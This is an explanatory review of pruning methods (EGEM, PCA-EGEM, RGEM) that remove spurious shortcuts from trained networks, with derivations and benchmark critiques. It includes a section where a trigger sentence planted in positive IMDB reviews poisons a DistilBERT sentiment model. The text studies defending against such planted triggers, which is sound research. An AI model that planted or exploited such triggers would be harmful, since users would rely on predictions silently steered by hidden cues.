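The paper's best evidence that a clean sample is enough comes from its movie review experiment, which did not involve user approval, as far as the paper describes it. The researchers added the same sentence to a quarter of the positive training reviews, then refined the network with 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews drawn at random from the validation set. When the sentence was added to every test review, pruning raised accuracy from 50 percent to 88.8 percent.

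Explanations filtered the data only in the portrait experiment, which required 75 percent of the relevance to fall inside the hair mask. This filter may have helped, because the original network treated shirt collars as evidence against blond hair, and a portrait whose collar carried more than a quarter of the relevance would have failed. But the mask would also tend to reject portraits with hair in an unusual place or under a hat. The paper does not report how many portraits the filter rejected or give a result without it, so the filter's contribution is unknown.

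Some recent work still uses simulated reviewers. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) removes a planted watermark from training data and emulates human oversight with a mask that marks where the watermark is. A human reviewer might overlook the watermark and would not know its location in advance.

### When a check of the heatmaps would change the result

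None of the user's images trigger a hidden shortcut, so she rejects nothing because of one, and the coefficients are the same as they would be without her check.

The check becomes useful if some tagged images have slipped into the sample. Take the tag neuron from the worked example, whose mean squared activation is 0.01 on a clean sample. Tagged images, on which its activation is 1, add to that. With *λ* = 0.1:

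| Share of the sample with a tag | Tag neuron's coefficient | Horse score of a tagged cat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.091 | 0.27 |
| 1% | 0.167 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.524 | 1.57 |
| 22% | 0.697 | 2.09 |

The cat score after pruning is 1.95, so the network classifies the tagged cat correctly in the first three rows and incorrectly in the last. A share of 22 percent would arise if 44 percent of the horse photographs carried tags, which is about the proportion of ImageNet's carton photographs that carry watermarks. The method tolerates a few stray tags without any inspection.

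Inspecting the explanations would help at the higher shares. In a tagged horse photograph, the shape neuron contributes 2 to the horse score and the tag neuron 3, so 60 percent of the relevance falls on the tag and an attentive user would reject the image. Rejecting all such images takes her back to the first row of the table. She would also have discovered the shortcut, and could then use methods that remove a known feature.

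### Preserving outputs instead of explanations

Linhardt and colleagues built a comparison method that uses no explanations at all. Response-guided exposure minimization (RGEM) changes only the network's last layer. For the weights **w** of one class score, and the activations **a** that enter the layer, it solves

$$\min_{\mathbf{w}}\;\mathbb{E}\left[(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{w}_{\text{old}}^{\top}\mathbf{a})^2\right]+\lambda\|\mathbf{w}\|^2$$

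The first term keeps the score close to its original value on the approved examples, and the second penalizes large weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives Σ(**w** − **w**_old) + λ**w** = 0, where Σ = E[**aa**ᵀ] is the matrix of average products of pairs of activations. With *I* for the identity matrix, the solution is

$$\mathbf{w}=(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{old}}$$

The paper notes that this makes the network less sensitive to directions missing from the user's data. It does not compare the formula with PCA-EGEM, but the comparison takes only a few lines. The matrix Σ has eigenvectors **v**_k, directions at right angles to one another along which it only stretches. The stretching factor σ_k is the mean squared position of the approved examples along **v**_k. Multiplying both sides of (Σ + λI)**w** = Σ**w**_old by **v**_kᵀ gives

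$$\mathbf{v}_k^{\top}\mathbf{w}=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_k+\lambda}\;\mathbf{v}_k^{\top}\mathbf{w}_{\text{old}}$$

This is the PCA-EGEM coefficient. RGEM applies it to the weights and PCA-EGEM applies it to the activations, but the score is the same either way because each direction contributes a weight times a position.

PCA-EGEM and RGEM differ only in that PCA-EGEM measures positions from the mean of the approved data, while RGEM measures them from zero. If RGEM can also adjust, without a penalty, the constant that the layer adds to the score, Σ becomes the covariance matrix. The two methods then give identical scores for every input at the same *λ*.

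They agree because, along principal directions, preserving explanations and preserving outputs amount to the same requirement. Write *δ_k* for the change in the weight along direction *k*. The change in the score is the sum of the terms *h_k δ_k*, and positions along different principal directions are uncorrelated over the approved examples, so the products of different terms average to zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\textstyle\sum_k h_k\delta_k\big)^2\Big]=\textstyle\sum_k\mathbb{E}[h_k^2]\,\delta_k^2$$

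The left side is the penalty for changing the output. The right side is the penalty for changing each direction's share of the explanation.

For single neurons the two penalties differ, and here the explanations do have an effect. Take the earlier pair of neurons that rise and fall together on the approved images, and a tag that raises the first and lowers the second. Let the horse score be twice the first neuron's activation. For an image with *t* = 2, a tag of strength 1 and *λ* = 0.1:

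| | Score without tag | Score with tag | Effect of one unit of neuron 1 | Effect of one unit of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.83 | 4.24 | 2 | 0 |
| EGEM | 2.76 | 4.14 | 1.95 | 0 |
| RGEM | 2.79 | 2.79 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| PCA-EGEM | 2.83 | 2.83 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

EGEM preserves the explanation, which attributes the prediction entirely to neuron 1, so the tag still influences the prediction. RGEM and PCA-EGEM remove the tag's influence by relying as much on neuron 2, which the original network ignored, as on neuron 1. If neuron 2 responds to grass, and every approved horse stands on grass, the refined network now depends on grass.

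Linhardt and colleagues warn that RGEM may pick up new spurious correlations from the user's small sample. They don't extend this warning to EGEM and PCA-EGEM because, they argue, these methods can only reduce a network's sensitivity. This is true of each neuron under EGEM, but under PCA-EGEM it is true along the principal directions, and the table shows that a single neuron's sensitivity can increase.

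### Pruning in many layers

The difference between PCA-EGEM and RGEM, then, is that PCA-EGEM works in many layers, but it does not need explanations to do so. The same calculation gives the same filter if a fully connected layer has to reproduce the sums it passes to the next layer, under the same penalty on its weights. Where PCA-EGEM does better than RGEM on the benchmarks, this is probably because of depth, centering and the choice of *λ*.

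There is some direct evidence that depth matters. Linhardt and colleagues made poisoned copies of ten training images per task and measured how well the activations at each layer separated the copies from the originals. The separation was clearest in layers close to the input for the skin patches and the gray frame, and just before the last layer for the mark on the digits. The sample is small, but the pattern fits their suggestion that a method confined to the last layer acts too late for some artifacts.

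One reason the paper gives for building the method on explanations is that methods such as LRP can assign relevance to any layer, and so give access to the higher-level concepts that a network builds on the way to its answer. This is a sensible reason to work inside the network, but the activations in those layers are available without an explanation method.

### Mistaken approval

Linhardt and colleagues concede that the method depends on accurate explanations and on the user reading them correctly. A user may lack attention or training, or may face more heatmaps than she has time to look at. The MNIST benchmark used 700 images for each of ten classes, which would take a real user more than 19 hours at ten seconds per heatmap. The researchers suggest grouping the explanations so that outliers stand out, or showing the user a small representative subset.

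If the user inspects only some of the images but computes the averages from all of them, the inspection is a spot check of the dataset. If she uses only the images she inspected, she has fewer examples to prune with, and the method removes more of what the network has legitimately learned.

If the user approves an image in which the network used a shortcut, she protects that shortcut, as in the lower rows of the contamination table. Rejecting a sound image is less dangerous but still harmful, because features that appear mainly in such images lose their signal. The false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found in the heatmaps of normal models would lead her to reject sound images.

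Recent studies give reasons to expect both. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments in which people learned to predict a classifier's decisions. Those who saw heatmaps marking whatever stands out in a picture, regardless of what the classifier used, predicted worse than those who saw no explanation. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) compared three versions of an explanation, with 27 or 28 participants each, that contained different amounts of trust-raising material, such as accuracy statistics. As the title says, this material led to unjustified support for the models. EGEM's user is in a similar position, because her network has excellent accuracy on her own images.

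Some shortcuts do not show up in a heatmap. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that heatmaps can miss a model's sensitivity to an object's size, position or color profile, and that they cannot highlight the absence of a feature. Two of EGEM's three authors, Müller and Montavon, also co-wrote this paper. The EGEM paper had already suggested moving to explanations based on concepts or on counterfactuals, which are minimally edited images that change the model's answer.

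### Experiments that could settle the question

Bender and colleagues ran the kind of control that EGEM lacks. Their method creates counterfactuals, asks a teacher whether each edit changed the feature that defines the class, and retrains the model on the corrected images. On a synthetic task they compared four teachers: a person, a model trained on data without the shortcut, a program given the location of the relevant feature, and one that answered at random. The first three improved the classifier. The random teacher reduced its accuracy to chance, which they take as proof that the feedback matters, beyond the extra images. This control is harsh because random answers put wrong labels into the training data. Randomly selecting clean images would do far less damage in EGEM, because at worst it could leave out useful features.

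The easiest experiment for EGEM would be to run the exact rule and the simplified one on the same layers and approved examples, choosing *λ* for each so that both lose the same amount of clean accuracy. The difference in poisoned accuracy would be the contribution of *d_j*. It should be largest near the output, where *d_j* depends most on the class.

To test the value of user approval, researchers would need to compare pruning with filtered and unfiltered data. They could rerun the portrait experiment with all correctly classified portraits, and again with a random subset as large as the filtered one, since a smaller sample changes the pruning by itself. On the benchmarks with known artifacts, they could also mix tagged images into the sample at several rates and ask people who have not been told about the tag to reject the images whose explanations look wrong.

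Comparing RGEM with PCA-EGEM restricted to the last layer would separate the effect of depth from that of centering. Linhardt and colleagues report none of these experiments. Delzer and Bender reimplemented five correction methods to compare them independently, but did not include EGEM.

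## How well does it remove watermarks, frames and patches?

To measure what happens when the missing artifact appears, Linhardt and colleagues compared accuracy on clean and poisoned data before and after pruning, using six image tasks and one film review task.

### The six image tasks

| Task | Network | Artifact | Affected class | Share of that class's training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ten digits | Small network with four layers | Three-pixel mark in the top left corner | 8 | 70% |
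| ISIC 2019, eight diagnoses | VGG-16 | Colored patch | Ordinary mole | 1.5% |
| ImageNet, carton against crate, envelope or packet (three separate tasks) | ResNet50 | Watermark and web address | Carton | 43.8% |
| ImageNet, mountain bike against tandem | VGG-16 | Gray frame | Mountain bike | 2.8% |

Apart from the mark on the eights, the artifacts were already in the photographs, and the networks learned from them in ordinary training. For the ImageNet tasks, the researchers used the pretrained networks that come with PyTorch, a popular programming library, so the benchmark includes shortcuts in models that anyone can download.

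Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, had already found the carton and mountain bike artifacts by grouping the heatmaps of whole ImageNet classes. Some carton photographs have Chinese characters across the center and a second mark in Latin letters at the bottom right, which also appears in many other classes. When the researchers pasted each mark separately onto every validation image from 100 ImageNet classes, the corner mark had only a weak effect on a VGG-16 network. They suggest that it is too small and that training often crops it out. Linhardt and colleagues paste both marks at once, so their carton results probably depend mostly on the characters in the center.

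Each ImageNet task in the benchmark uses only two of the dataset's 1,000 classes. The researchers paired the affected class with the class that the network was worst at distinguishing from it. On the carton training images, the probabilities that a ResNet50 gave to "carton" and "crate" differed by 0.685 on average. The differences for envelope and packet were 0.691 and 0.695. For mountain bikes, the closest class was the tandem ("bicycle-built-for-two" in ImageNet), with a difference of 0.834.

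The researchers chose similar classes because they did not expect a natural artifact to be strong enough to make a network confuse dissimilar ones. This is reasonable for a test of whether pruning works, since there has to be some damage to repair. But the tasks therefore show the shortcuts where they can do the most harm, and a watermark that makes a network mistake a crate for a carton may not affect how it classifies a photograph of a dog.

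### Pruning and testing

The researchers used 700 approved examples per class, repeating some where they had fewer. Only about 700 of ImageNet's roughly 1,200 carton training images are free of watermarks, and the network misclassifies some of those, so the carton sample almost certainly contains repeats.

All of these images came from the networks' training data. The user in the paper's scenario has no access to that data, and her own photographs would differ from it in other ways besides the artifact, such as camera or lighting. Her sample would probably cover the network's useful features less well than the researchers' sample, so pruning might reduce clean accuracy more than it did in the benchmark.

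The researchers made the poisoned test sets as follows:

- **MNIST:** They added the corner mark to each digit.
- **ISIC 2019:** They cut one colored patch out of a photograph and pasted it onto the others.
- **Carton tasks:** They pasted a transparent copy of the watermark in the center and a recreated web address at the bottom right.
- **Mountain bike task:** They shrank each photograph to fit inside the gray frame, since pasting the frame on top could have covered part of a bicycle.

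For MNIST and ISIC 2019, the researchers tested on 1,000 randomly chosen test images in each run. For ImageNet, they used all 50 validation images of each class and their mirror images. They reported the average of five runs.

Pruning strength depends on the slack, which is the loss of validation accuracy that the user accepts. In the main experiments the slack was 5 percent, and the researchers chose the strongest pruning within that limit.

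### The methods under comparison

Besides the original network, EGEM and PCA-EGEM, the comparison includes three other ways of using the same approved examples. One is RGEM, described earlier, which changes only the last layer and is meant to preserve the original scores.

Ridge also changes only the last layer, but it replaces the original weights with new ones fitted to predict the correct labels, with a penalty on large weights. RGEM instead learns from the original network's scores. Deep feature reweighting, a method equivalent to Ridge, has worked well against Clever Hans strategies when researchers could tune it on images with the spurious feature, but the user of a third-party model has no such images.

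Retrain continues to train the whole network on the approved examples, for between 1 and 100 passes through the data. Many users would do this anyway with a downloaded model. The researchers applied the same 5 percent slack to all of these methods. Within that limit, they chose the largest penalty for RGEM and Ridge and the largest number of passes for Retrain.

### Results on the digits

Linhardt and colleagues show the accuracies in bar charts and describe the main differences mostly without exact figures. On MNIST, the original network lost about 30 percent of its clean accuracy when every test digit carried the mark. About nine in ten test digits are not eights, so the mark must have changed the network's answer for roughly a third of those.

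All of the methods repaired most of the damage. Their clean and poisoned accuracies were both within 4 percent of the original network's clean accuracy. EGEM and PCA-EGEM lost slightly more clean accuracy than the others, but their clean and poisoned accuracies were nearly equal, so someone who can measure only clean accuracy can use it to estimate how the network will do when the mark appears.

The digits are an easy test because the network is small and even ordinary retraining removed most of its dependence on the mark. So this result gives little reason to prefer pruning.

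### Results on the skin lesions

ISIC 2019 was harder, and no method completely removed the network's response to the colored patches. EGEM and PCA-EGEM had the highest poisoned accuracy and the smallest gap between clean and poisoned accuracy. PCA-EGEM kept its clean accuracy and was the only method to raise poisoned accuracy by more than 10 percentage points.

There is independent evidence that patches mislead networks of this type. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) describes a study in which researchers trained a VGG-16 network to diagnose skin cancer, then added patches to some images and digitally removed them from others. The network relied partly on the patches when it classified lesions as benign, and it misdiagnosed significantly more malignant lesions when patches were added to their images.

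Missing a melanoma is the dangerous error, and overall accuracy partly hides it. A patch pushes the network toward "ordinary mole", which does no harm when the image shows one, so the more ordinary moles there are in the test sample, the smaller the drop in accuracy will look. Linhardt and colleagues do not report how many melanomas the network missed before and after pruning, the figure a clinic would most want.

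Retrain was the only method to improve clean accuracy on the skin lesions, but its poisoned accuracy was almost the same as the original network's. Linhardt and colleagues conclude that a limited number of images without a feature is not enough to make a network forget it. This fits how networks learn. Training changes a weight in proportion to the activation of its input neuron, so if the tag neuron from the horse example stays at zero on every approved photograph, its weight of 3 never changes.

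The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may also have played a part. For the skin lesions, the researchers retrained at a rate of 0.0000001, a thousandth of the rate they had first used to train the network on skin images and a ten-thousandth of the rate they used to retrain the MNIST network. With steps that small, the weights could hardly change. The comparison shows that gentle retraining fails on this task, but more aggressive retraining might have done better.

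### Results on ImageNet

PCA-EGEM was the most robust method on two of the three carton tasks. On the third, cartons and envelopes, Retrain had the highest accuracy on both clean and poisoned images. Linhardt and colleagues attribute this to how they chose the pruning strength, since a different slack would have suited this task better. They may be right, but a user would have to choose the strength without knowing the accuracy on poisoned images, so she could lose accuracy for the same reason.

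The clean test images for the carton tasks may already contain watermarks. The researchers removed the one mountain bike test image with a gray frame, but they do not mention doing the same for watermarked cartons, which are far more common. If the validation images resemble the training images, about 22 of the 50 cartons carry a watermark. The shortcut would then raise the original network's clean accuracy, and part of any drop after pruning would come from losing the shortcut. That would make the comparison slightly unfair to pruning.

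On the mountain bike task, no method improved on the original network's poisoned accuracy. Linhardt and colleagues suggest that the frame had so little effect that the loss from pruning outweighed the gain. The choice of classes supports this explanation, since the network separates mountain bikes from tandems more clearly than it separates cartons from crates. The test images may also contribute, because a bicycle in a shrunken photograph is harder to recognize even if the network ignores the frame, and pruning cannot fix that.

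The researchers conclude that pruning is not always beneficial, and that the user should decide based on whether she can tolerate the loss of clean accuracy. If this user had pruned her network, she would have lost clean accuracy without any benefit, and she would have had no way to discover that pruning hadn't helped.

They also checked how much each method changed the networks' output scores, which ideally would change only on images with the artifact. None achieved this, but EGEM, PCA-EGEM and RGEM changed the scores comparatively little on clean images and often distinctly more on images with the artifact. This suggests that these methods weaken the response to the artifact more than they weaken the network in general.

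### Rare artifacts and strong shortcuts

The frequencies in the table do not predict how much a network depends on an artifact. Patches appear in 1.5 percent of the mole images, but the network depended on them enough that PCA-EGEM gained more than 10 points. Gray frames appear in 2.8 percent of the mountain bike images but had only a small effect.

Anders and colleagues found similar variation under controlled conditions. They trained ten networks on MNIST, each with 20 percent of the training images of a different digit colored. When they colored every test image, some networks were only slightly affected, while others fell to an accuracy of about 10 percent, which is what a network would score by giving the same answer for every image.

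A user therefore can't infer from the rarity of an artifact that it is harmless.

### What pasted artifacts can and cannot test

Testing with pasted-in artifacts covers only part of the real problem. The test used a single patch, but real patches differ in color, size and position. If the photographs with real patches also tend to share a camera or a type of lighting, the network may have learned those cues too, and a pasted patch would not trigger them.

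ISIC 2019 may contain other shortcuts. *ICON decomposition* (2026), which proposes a measure of how much a network relies on particular concepts, reports that red coloring is more common in images of ordinary moles, rulers in images of melanomas, and reflections in images of benign keratosis, another harmless growth. The correlations are weak, between 0.16 and 0.22. The only images Linhardt and colleagues removed from their approved data were those with patches. The approved images presumably still included rulers and reflections, so pruning would have tended to preserve any reliance the network had on them. The benchmark did not test for this.

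Some of the drop in accuracy may also occur because the artifact interferes with the image, as when a pasted patch covers part of the lesion. Linhardt and colleagues expect even an ideal network to react to this, but they do not measure it separately in their benchmark.

*ICON decomposition* includes a control that would help here. It trains a network on skin images after removing all 795 that contain a certain microscope artifact. That network cannot have learned to use the artifact, so its true reliance on it should be zero. If Linhardt and colleagues had trained a network without patches and tested it on the poisoned skin images, its drop in accuracy would have shown how much of the damage came from interference. Pruning could at best repair the rest. The same control would help to explain the mountain bike result.

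The ImageNet test sets are also very small, with 100 photographs per task (99 for mountain bikes), and the mirror images add little new information. If a network's true accuracy were 90 percent, a random set of 100 photographs would typically give a result about 3 points too high or too low. Comparisons between methods are more reliable because every method is tested on the same photographs. But each photograph counts for about one percentage point, so a small difference between two methods may reflect only two or three photographs.

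The five runs don't reduce this uncertainty. The ImageNet runs used the same networks and test photographs, and differed mainly in which approved examples the researchers drew. For cartons, even the examples can't have differed much, since the researchers needed nearly all of the clean images every time. The spread between runs shows how much the result depends on the approved examples, not how much it would change with new test photographs.

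### A different way to score the same problem

In their later benchmark, Bender and colleagues pasted a copyright tag onto portraits and made its opacity depend, most of the time, on whether the person was smiling. They scored each network by averaging its accuracy over four groups of test images (smiling or not, with the tag as a cue or without it).

This score averages accuracy over four groups, two with the spurious feature and two without. If the classes are the same size, the first two groups average to the poisoned accuracy and the other two to the clean accuracy, so the score is the midpoint of the two accuracies.

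The original network in that benchmark scored 51.3 percent. A network that looked only at the tag would score 50 percent, because it would be right for two of the groups and wrong for the other two. The original network had therefore learned almost nothing about smiles. A user with untagged portraits would probably have noticed the shortcut, because the network would have classified most of the smiling people as unsmiling.

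EGEM is designed for a different kind of network, one that has learned both the right features and a shortcut. Because 30 percent of the eights in the MNIST network's training data lacked the mark, the network also had to learn the shape of an eight. Pruning can leave a network to rely on such features only if it has already learned them.

### Film reviews

For the film review experiment, the researchers took a version of DistilBERT already trained to recognize positive and negative statements and trained it further on IMDB reviews. They added the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion" to some of the positive reviews. They chose it because it would be plausible in a film review and could be a phrase that a particular reviewer habitually uses.

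They then pruned the network with PCA-EGEM at a slack of 5 percent. These are the accuracies they report:

| | Clean reviews | Sentence added to every review |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 92.4% | 50.0% |
| After PCA-EGEM | 90.1% | 88.8% |

The test set is half positive and half negative, so the original network would get 50 percent accuracy by calling every review positive. Pruning recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy but lowered accuracy on clean reviews by 2.3 points. This is the clearest success in the paper and the only one outside image classification. However, it is a single result for a single sentence, and the researchers do not report how much it varies between runs.

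Unexpectedly, the shortcut came largely from the "fine" in "unrefined". DistilBERT breaks uncommon words into pieces, and it splits this one into "un", "re", "fine" and "d". The researchers wrote two short reviews, one calling a film great and the other calling it terrible, and added the sentence to both. They then replaced each piece in turn with a placeholder for an unknown word and recorded how the prediction changed. The original network responded mainly to the added sentence, and especially to "fine". After pruning, this response was much weaker.

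Linhardt and colleagues think that "fine" stood out because DistilBERT already treated it as relevant to sentiment. When they repeated the experiment with "But that's just my opinion.", DistilBERT developed no shortcut, although the sentence should have predicted the label just as well. The network seems to have strengthened a signal it already had rather than learning a new one.

This makes the success of the pruning somewhat surprising. People write "fine" in film reviews, so some of the 2,000 approved reviews presumably contained it. The neurons that respond to the word would then have been active on the approved data, and the method tends to preserve such neurons. Perhaps the network represented the word differently inside "unrefined", or the response in ordinary reviews was too weak to protect it. The experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities.

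On these figures, pruning improves accuracy if more than about 6 percent of reviews contain the sentence. If a share *q* of both positive and negative reviews contains it, the original network has an expected accuracy of 92.4 − 42.4*q* percent and the pruned network 90.1 − 1.3*q* percent, which are equal when *q* is about 0.056. Below that share, pruning slightly lowers accuracy but protects against a larger loss if the sentence becomes more common.

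As with the tagged horses and cats, the original network would do worse if only the negative reviews had the sentence than if all the reviews did. It would score about 46 percent, assuming that its clean accuracy is the same for both classes.

The pruned network could still have a weaker version of the same bias, despite its 88.8 percent accuracy. It would get this score if it were right about 95 percent of the positive reviews and 82.6 percent of the negative ones, or if it were equally accurate on both. Linhardt and colleagues do not report accuracy for each class.

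## Which shortcuts survive the pruning, and why?

PCA-EGEM removed most of the effect of a sentence added to film reviews, but colored patches still misled the skin lesion network after every treatment. Whether a shortcut survives depends on where its spurious feature acts inside the network and whether the approved examples activate the same part of it.

Adding a spurious feature to an input changes the activations in each layer. Write **v** for the change in one layer and **w** for the weights with which a neuron in the next layer reads it. After PCA-EGEM, the change that reaches this neuron is

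$$\sum_k c_k\,(U_k^{\top}\mathbf{v})(U_k^{\top}\mathbf{w})$$

where the *U_k* are the principal directions of the approved data and the *c_k* their coefficients. In the original network, every *c_k* is 1.

Pruning therefore succeeds if the spurious feature acts through directions in which the approved data have variance far below *λ*. For EGEM, this condition applies to individual neurons, so each neuron that carries the feature must be almost inactive on the approved examples.

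### Four artifacts on handwritten digits

Linhardt and colleagues ran another MNIST experiment to test how the type of artifact affects the results. Besides the corner mark, they tried blurring the image, removing the lower part of the digit, and shifting the colors. They used 50 approved examples per class instead of 700, kept the slack at 5 percent, and averaged the results over ten runs. They report the accuracies only in a bar chart.

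The corner mark and the missing lower part, the two artifacts that affect only one region of the image, reduced the original network's accuracy the most. The researchers think a convolutional network can pick up such cues easily, for example with a single filter. Blur and color shift were equally common in training but did less harm, so there was less for pruning to repair.

EGEM worked well only on the corner mark. In the other three cases it reduced accuracy. PCA-EGEM kept accuracy high for all four artifacts.

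To explain the difference, the researchers measured how many neurons each artifact affects. They took 100 images of the digit 8, recorded a layer's activations with and without the artifact, and computed

$$\frac{\|\mathbf{a}_{\text{CH}}-\mathbf{a}\|_2}{\|\mathbf{a}_{\text{CH}}-\mathbf{a}\|_1}$$

where **a** holds the activations for the clean image and **a**_CH those for the image with the artifact. The top is the ordinary length of the change and the bottom is the sum of its absolute values. The ratio is 1 if the artifact changes a single neuron. If it changes *n* neurons by the same amount, the ratio is 1/√*n*, or about 0.07 for the 200 neurons in the MNIST network's widest layer.

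The corner mark had the highest ratio. Linhardt and colleagues suggest that a few filters or neurons represent the mark, so EGEM can turn them down without changing much else, while the other artifacts change many neurons that the network also uses to recognize digits.

This is plausible, but the ratio does not directly measure whether EGEM can remove an artifact. An artifact that changes only one neuron has a ratio of 1, but EGEM would preserve it if every approved digit also activated that neuron. EGEM would remove an artifact spread evenly over 100 neurons, which has a ratio of 0.1, if all 100 were silent on the approved data. A better measure would weight each neuron's change by its pruning coefficient.

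PCA-EGEM can handle the corner mark as well because it is at least as strict with single neurons. Suppose an artifact changes only neuron *i*. At the same *λ*, the share of the change that remains in neuron *i* after PCA-EGEM is never larger than the share EGEM keeps:

$$\sum_k U_{ik}^2\,\frac{r_k}{r_k+\lambda}\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{Var}(a_i)}{\mathrm{Var}(a_i)+\lambda}\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]+\lambda}$$

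Here *r_k* is the variance of the approved data along direction *k*. The squares *U_ik*² add up to 1, and the average of the *r_k* weighted by them is the variance of neuron *i*. Since *r*/(*r* + *λ*) rises ever more slowly as *r* grows, the weighted average of the coefficients *r_k*/(*r_k* + *λ*) is at most the coefficient computed from neuron *i*'s variance. The second inequality holds because a neuron's variance is at most its mean square. However, PCA-EGEM may move part of the change to other neurons.

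The missing lower part shows a second weakness of EGEM. This artifact switches off neurons that are active on normal digits, and EGEM passes on nearly all of the drop in activation. The centering in PCA-EGEM holds such a neuron steady if its activation never varies on the approved images. Real digits vary in their lower half, so this protection would be partial.

Linhardt and colleagues attribute PCA-EGEM's success to its use of principal directions. Its centering may have contributed too, since blur and color shift also alter neurons that are active on clean digits. Running EGEM with centered activations would separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't include that test.

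The experiment also uses a small network and an easy task. The researchers suspect that the MNIST network learned only a few important features and that one of its layers already keeps the corner mark nearly separate from the other features. Larger networks separate features less cleanly.

### When the tag resembles approved content

In the earlier example, two neurons rise and fall together on the approved images, while a tag raises one and lowers the other. PCA-EGEM removes the tag's effect completely because activations on the approved images never vary in that direction.

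Now suppose the tag raises the first neuron by 3 and leaves the second unchanged. This shifts the position along the approved direction (1, 1)/√2 by 3/√2 = 2.12. PCA-EGEM removes the part of the change perpendicular to that direction, but it only reduces the shift along it from 2.12 to 2.07.

The effect on the answer depends on how the next layer uses the two neurons:

| What the next layer reads | Tag's effect originally | After EGEM | After PCA-EGEM |
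|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 minus neuron 2 | 3 | 2.93 | 0 |
| Neuron 1 alone | 3 | 2.93 | 1.46 |
| Neuron 1 plus neuron 2 | 3 | 2.93 | 2.93 |

If the next layer adds the two neurons, PCA-EGEM does no better than EGEM.

Pruning more layers would not help much. In the example, the approved images have positions 0 and 4 along the shared direction, with a mean of 2. An image at position 2 ends up at 4.07 after a tag is added and the layer is pruned, while an untagged image at position 4 ends up at 3.95. The later layers receive almost the same activations for both images, so they cannot distinguish the tag from a strong but legitimate signal.

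A larger *λ* also does not separate the tag from the variation that the user has checked. With *λ* = 4, PCA-EGEM halves both the tag's surviving shift and the checked variation.

Researchers call features entangled when they share neurons or directions in this way. Linhardt and colleagues expect entanglement in most deep networks. They write that pruning may therefore damage a useful feature that shares a direction with something absent from the approved data, or leave in place a spurious feature that shares a direction with something present in them.

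### Cartons and packets

The carton tasks may be an example of the second consequence. When Linhardt and colleagues weakened the pruning by reducing the slack from 5 to 1 percent, poisoned accuracy averaged over all tasks hardly changed, but it fell on the carton tasks, especially the one that pairs cartons with packets. They suggest that some approved photographs contain features similar to the watermark. These photographs would activate the same directions as the watermark and so protect those directions from pruning.

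The paper does not identify the similar features. Printed text is an obvious candidate, since cartons and packets often have lettering and the watermark consists of Chinese characters and a web address. If the network detects the lettering and the watermark with the same channels, the user's clean photographs would protect its response to the watermark from pruning.

Some of the difference between packets and the other classes could also arise because the second class (crate, envelope or packet) loses features it needs at a different pruning strength in each task. Linhardt and colleagues assume this happens, since all three carton tasks use the same watermark yet did best at different pruning strengths. They could check for overlap between the watermark and the approved data by pasting the watermark onto photographs and measuring how much of the resulting change lies along directions with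 high variance in the approved data. The paper does not report this measurement.

The architecture can also create overlap. ResNet50, the network in the carton tasks, averages each channel over the whole image just before its last layer. A watermark in the center and a cardboard edge at the side may activate the same channel at different positions, but averaging combines both activations into one number.

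*Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) examined this averaging step using small CIFAR-10 photographs combined with MNIST digits that correlated with the class. A network trained without that correlation reached close to 100 percent on the paper's score. In a network trained with it, the object and digit features were still largely separate in the feature maps, but the averaging merged them, and the network's predictions scored 69.9 percent. Retraining the last layer raised the score only to 81.6 percent, because the features reaching that layer were already mixed.

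EGEM is exposed to the same problem in every convolutional layer, since it gives each channel one coefficient for the whole image.

### Early and late layers

The depth of a layer matters too. As the comparison of clean images with poisoned copies showed, the skin patches and the gray frame were easiest to detect in the early layers, and the mark on the digits just before the last layer. Linhardt and colleagues measured this with the cosine distance, which is 0 for two sets of activations that point in the same direction. Write *W* for the average distance between images in the same group, clean or poisoned, and *B* for the average distance between images from different groups. Their separability score then simplifies to

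$$R^2=\frac{B-W}{B+W}$$

The score is 0 if the artifact makes no difference on average and approaches 1 if the two groups are far apart compared with the spread inside each. If *B* is three times *W*, the score is 0.5.

Early layers of an image classifier mostly respond to simple properties such as color and edges, and a colored patch stands out there. Deeper in the network, the responses to the patch and to the color of the lesions may mix. Approved images also contain colored lesions, so pruning would leave the directions that carry this mixed signal mostly intact.

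If so, pruning has to remove the patch's influence in the early layers. But Linhardt and colleagues pruned later layers more strongly than early ones, and the first refined layer hardly at all. This may partly explain why no method completely removed the patches' effect. The schedule suited the digits better because their mark was most distinct near the output.

Other studies find similar variation. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) trained networks on chest X-rays in which an artificial cue always appeared with the disease, then attached small classifiers to the intermediate layers. These classifiers became overconfident in the earliest layers when the cue was diffuse noise, and mostly in the later layers when it was a localized mark. The skin patches are also localized, yet they were easiest to detect in early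 layers, so an artifact's size and position are not enough to predict where the network represents it.

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy, 2025) measured how much each layer contributes to shortcut learning by training four types of network, including VGG and ResNet, on clean and skewed versions of three image datasets. Shortcut learning was spread over the whole network. Shallow layers mostly encoded spurious features, while deeper layers mostly lost features that predict the class on clean data. This supports pruning in many layers, but pruning cannot restore the useful features that the deeper layers have lost. Tsoy concludes that general methods against shortcuts are hard to design and that methods tailored to a dataset and architecture are more promising.

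A high separability score is only a weak indication of where to prune, because the network may not use the artifact at that layer. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that a late layer may contain information that has no effect on the answer, and that information may affect the answer before a simple classifier can detect it. The score also doesn't measure whether the artifact's direction overlaps with the variation among approved images.

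### Backgrounds and other common content

All the artifacts discussed so far can be absent from an image. Delzer and Bender distinguish them from features such as background color or object size, which always have some value. The user therefore cannot collect samples that lack these features.

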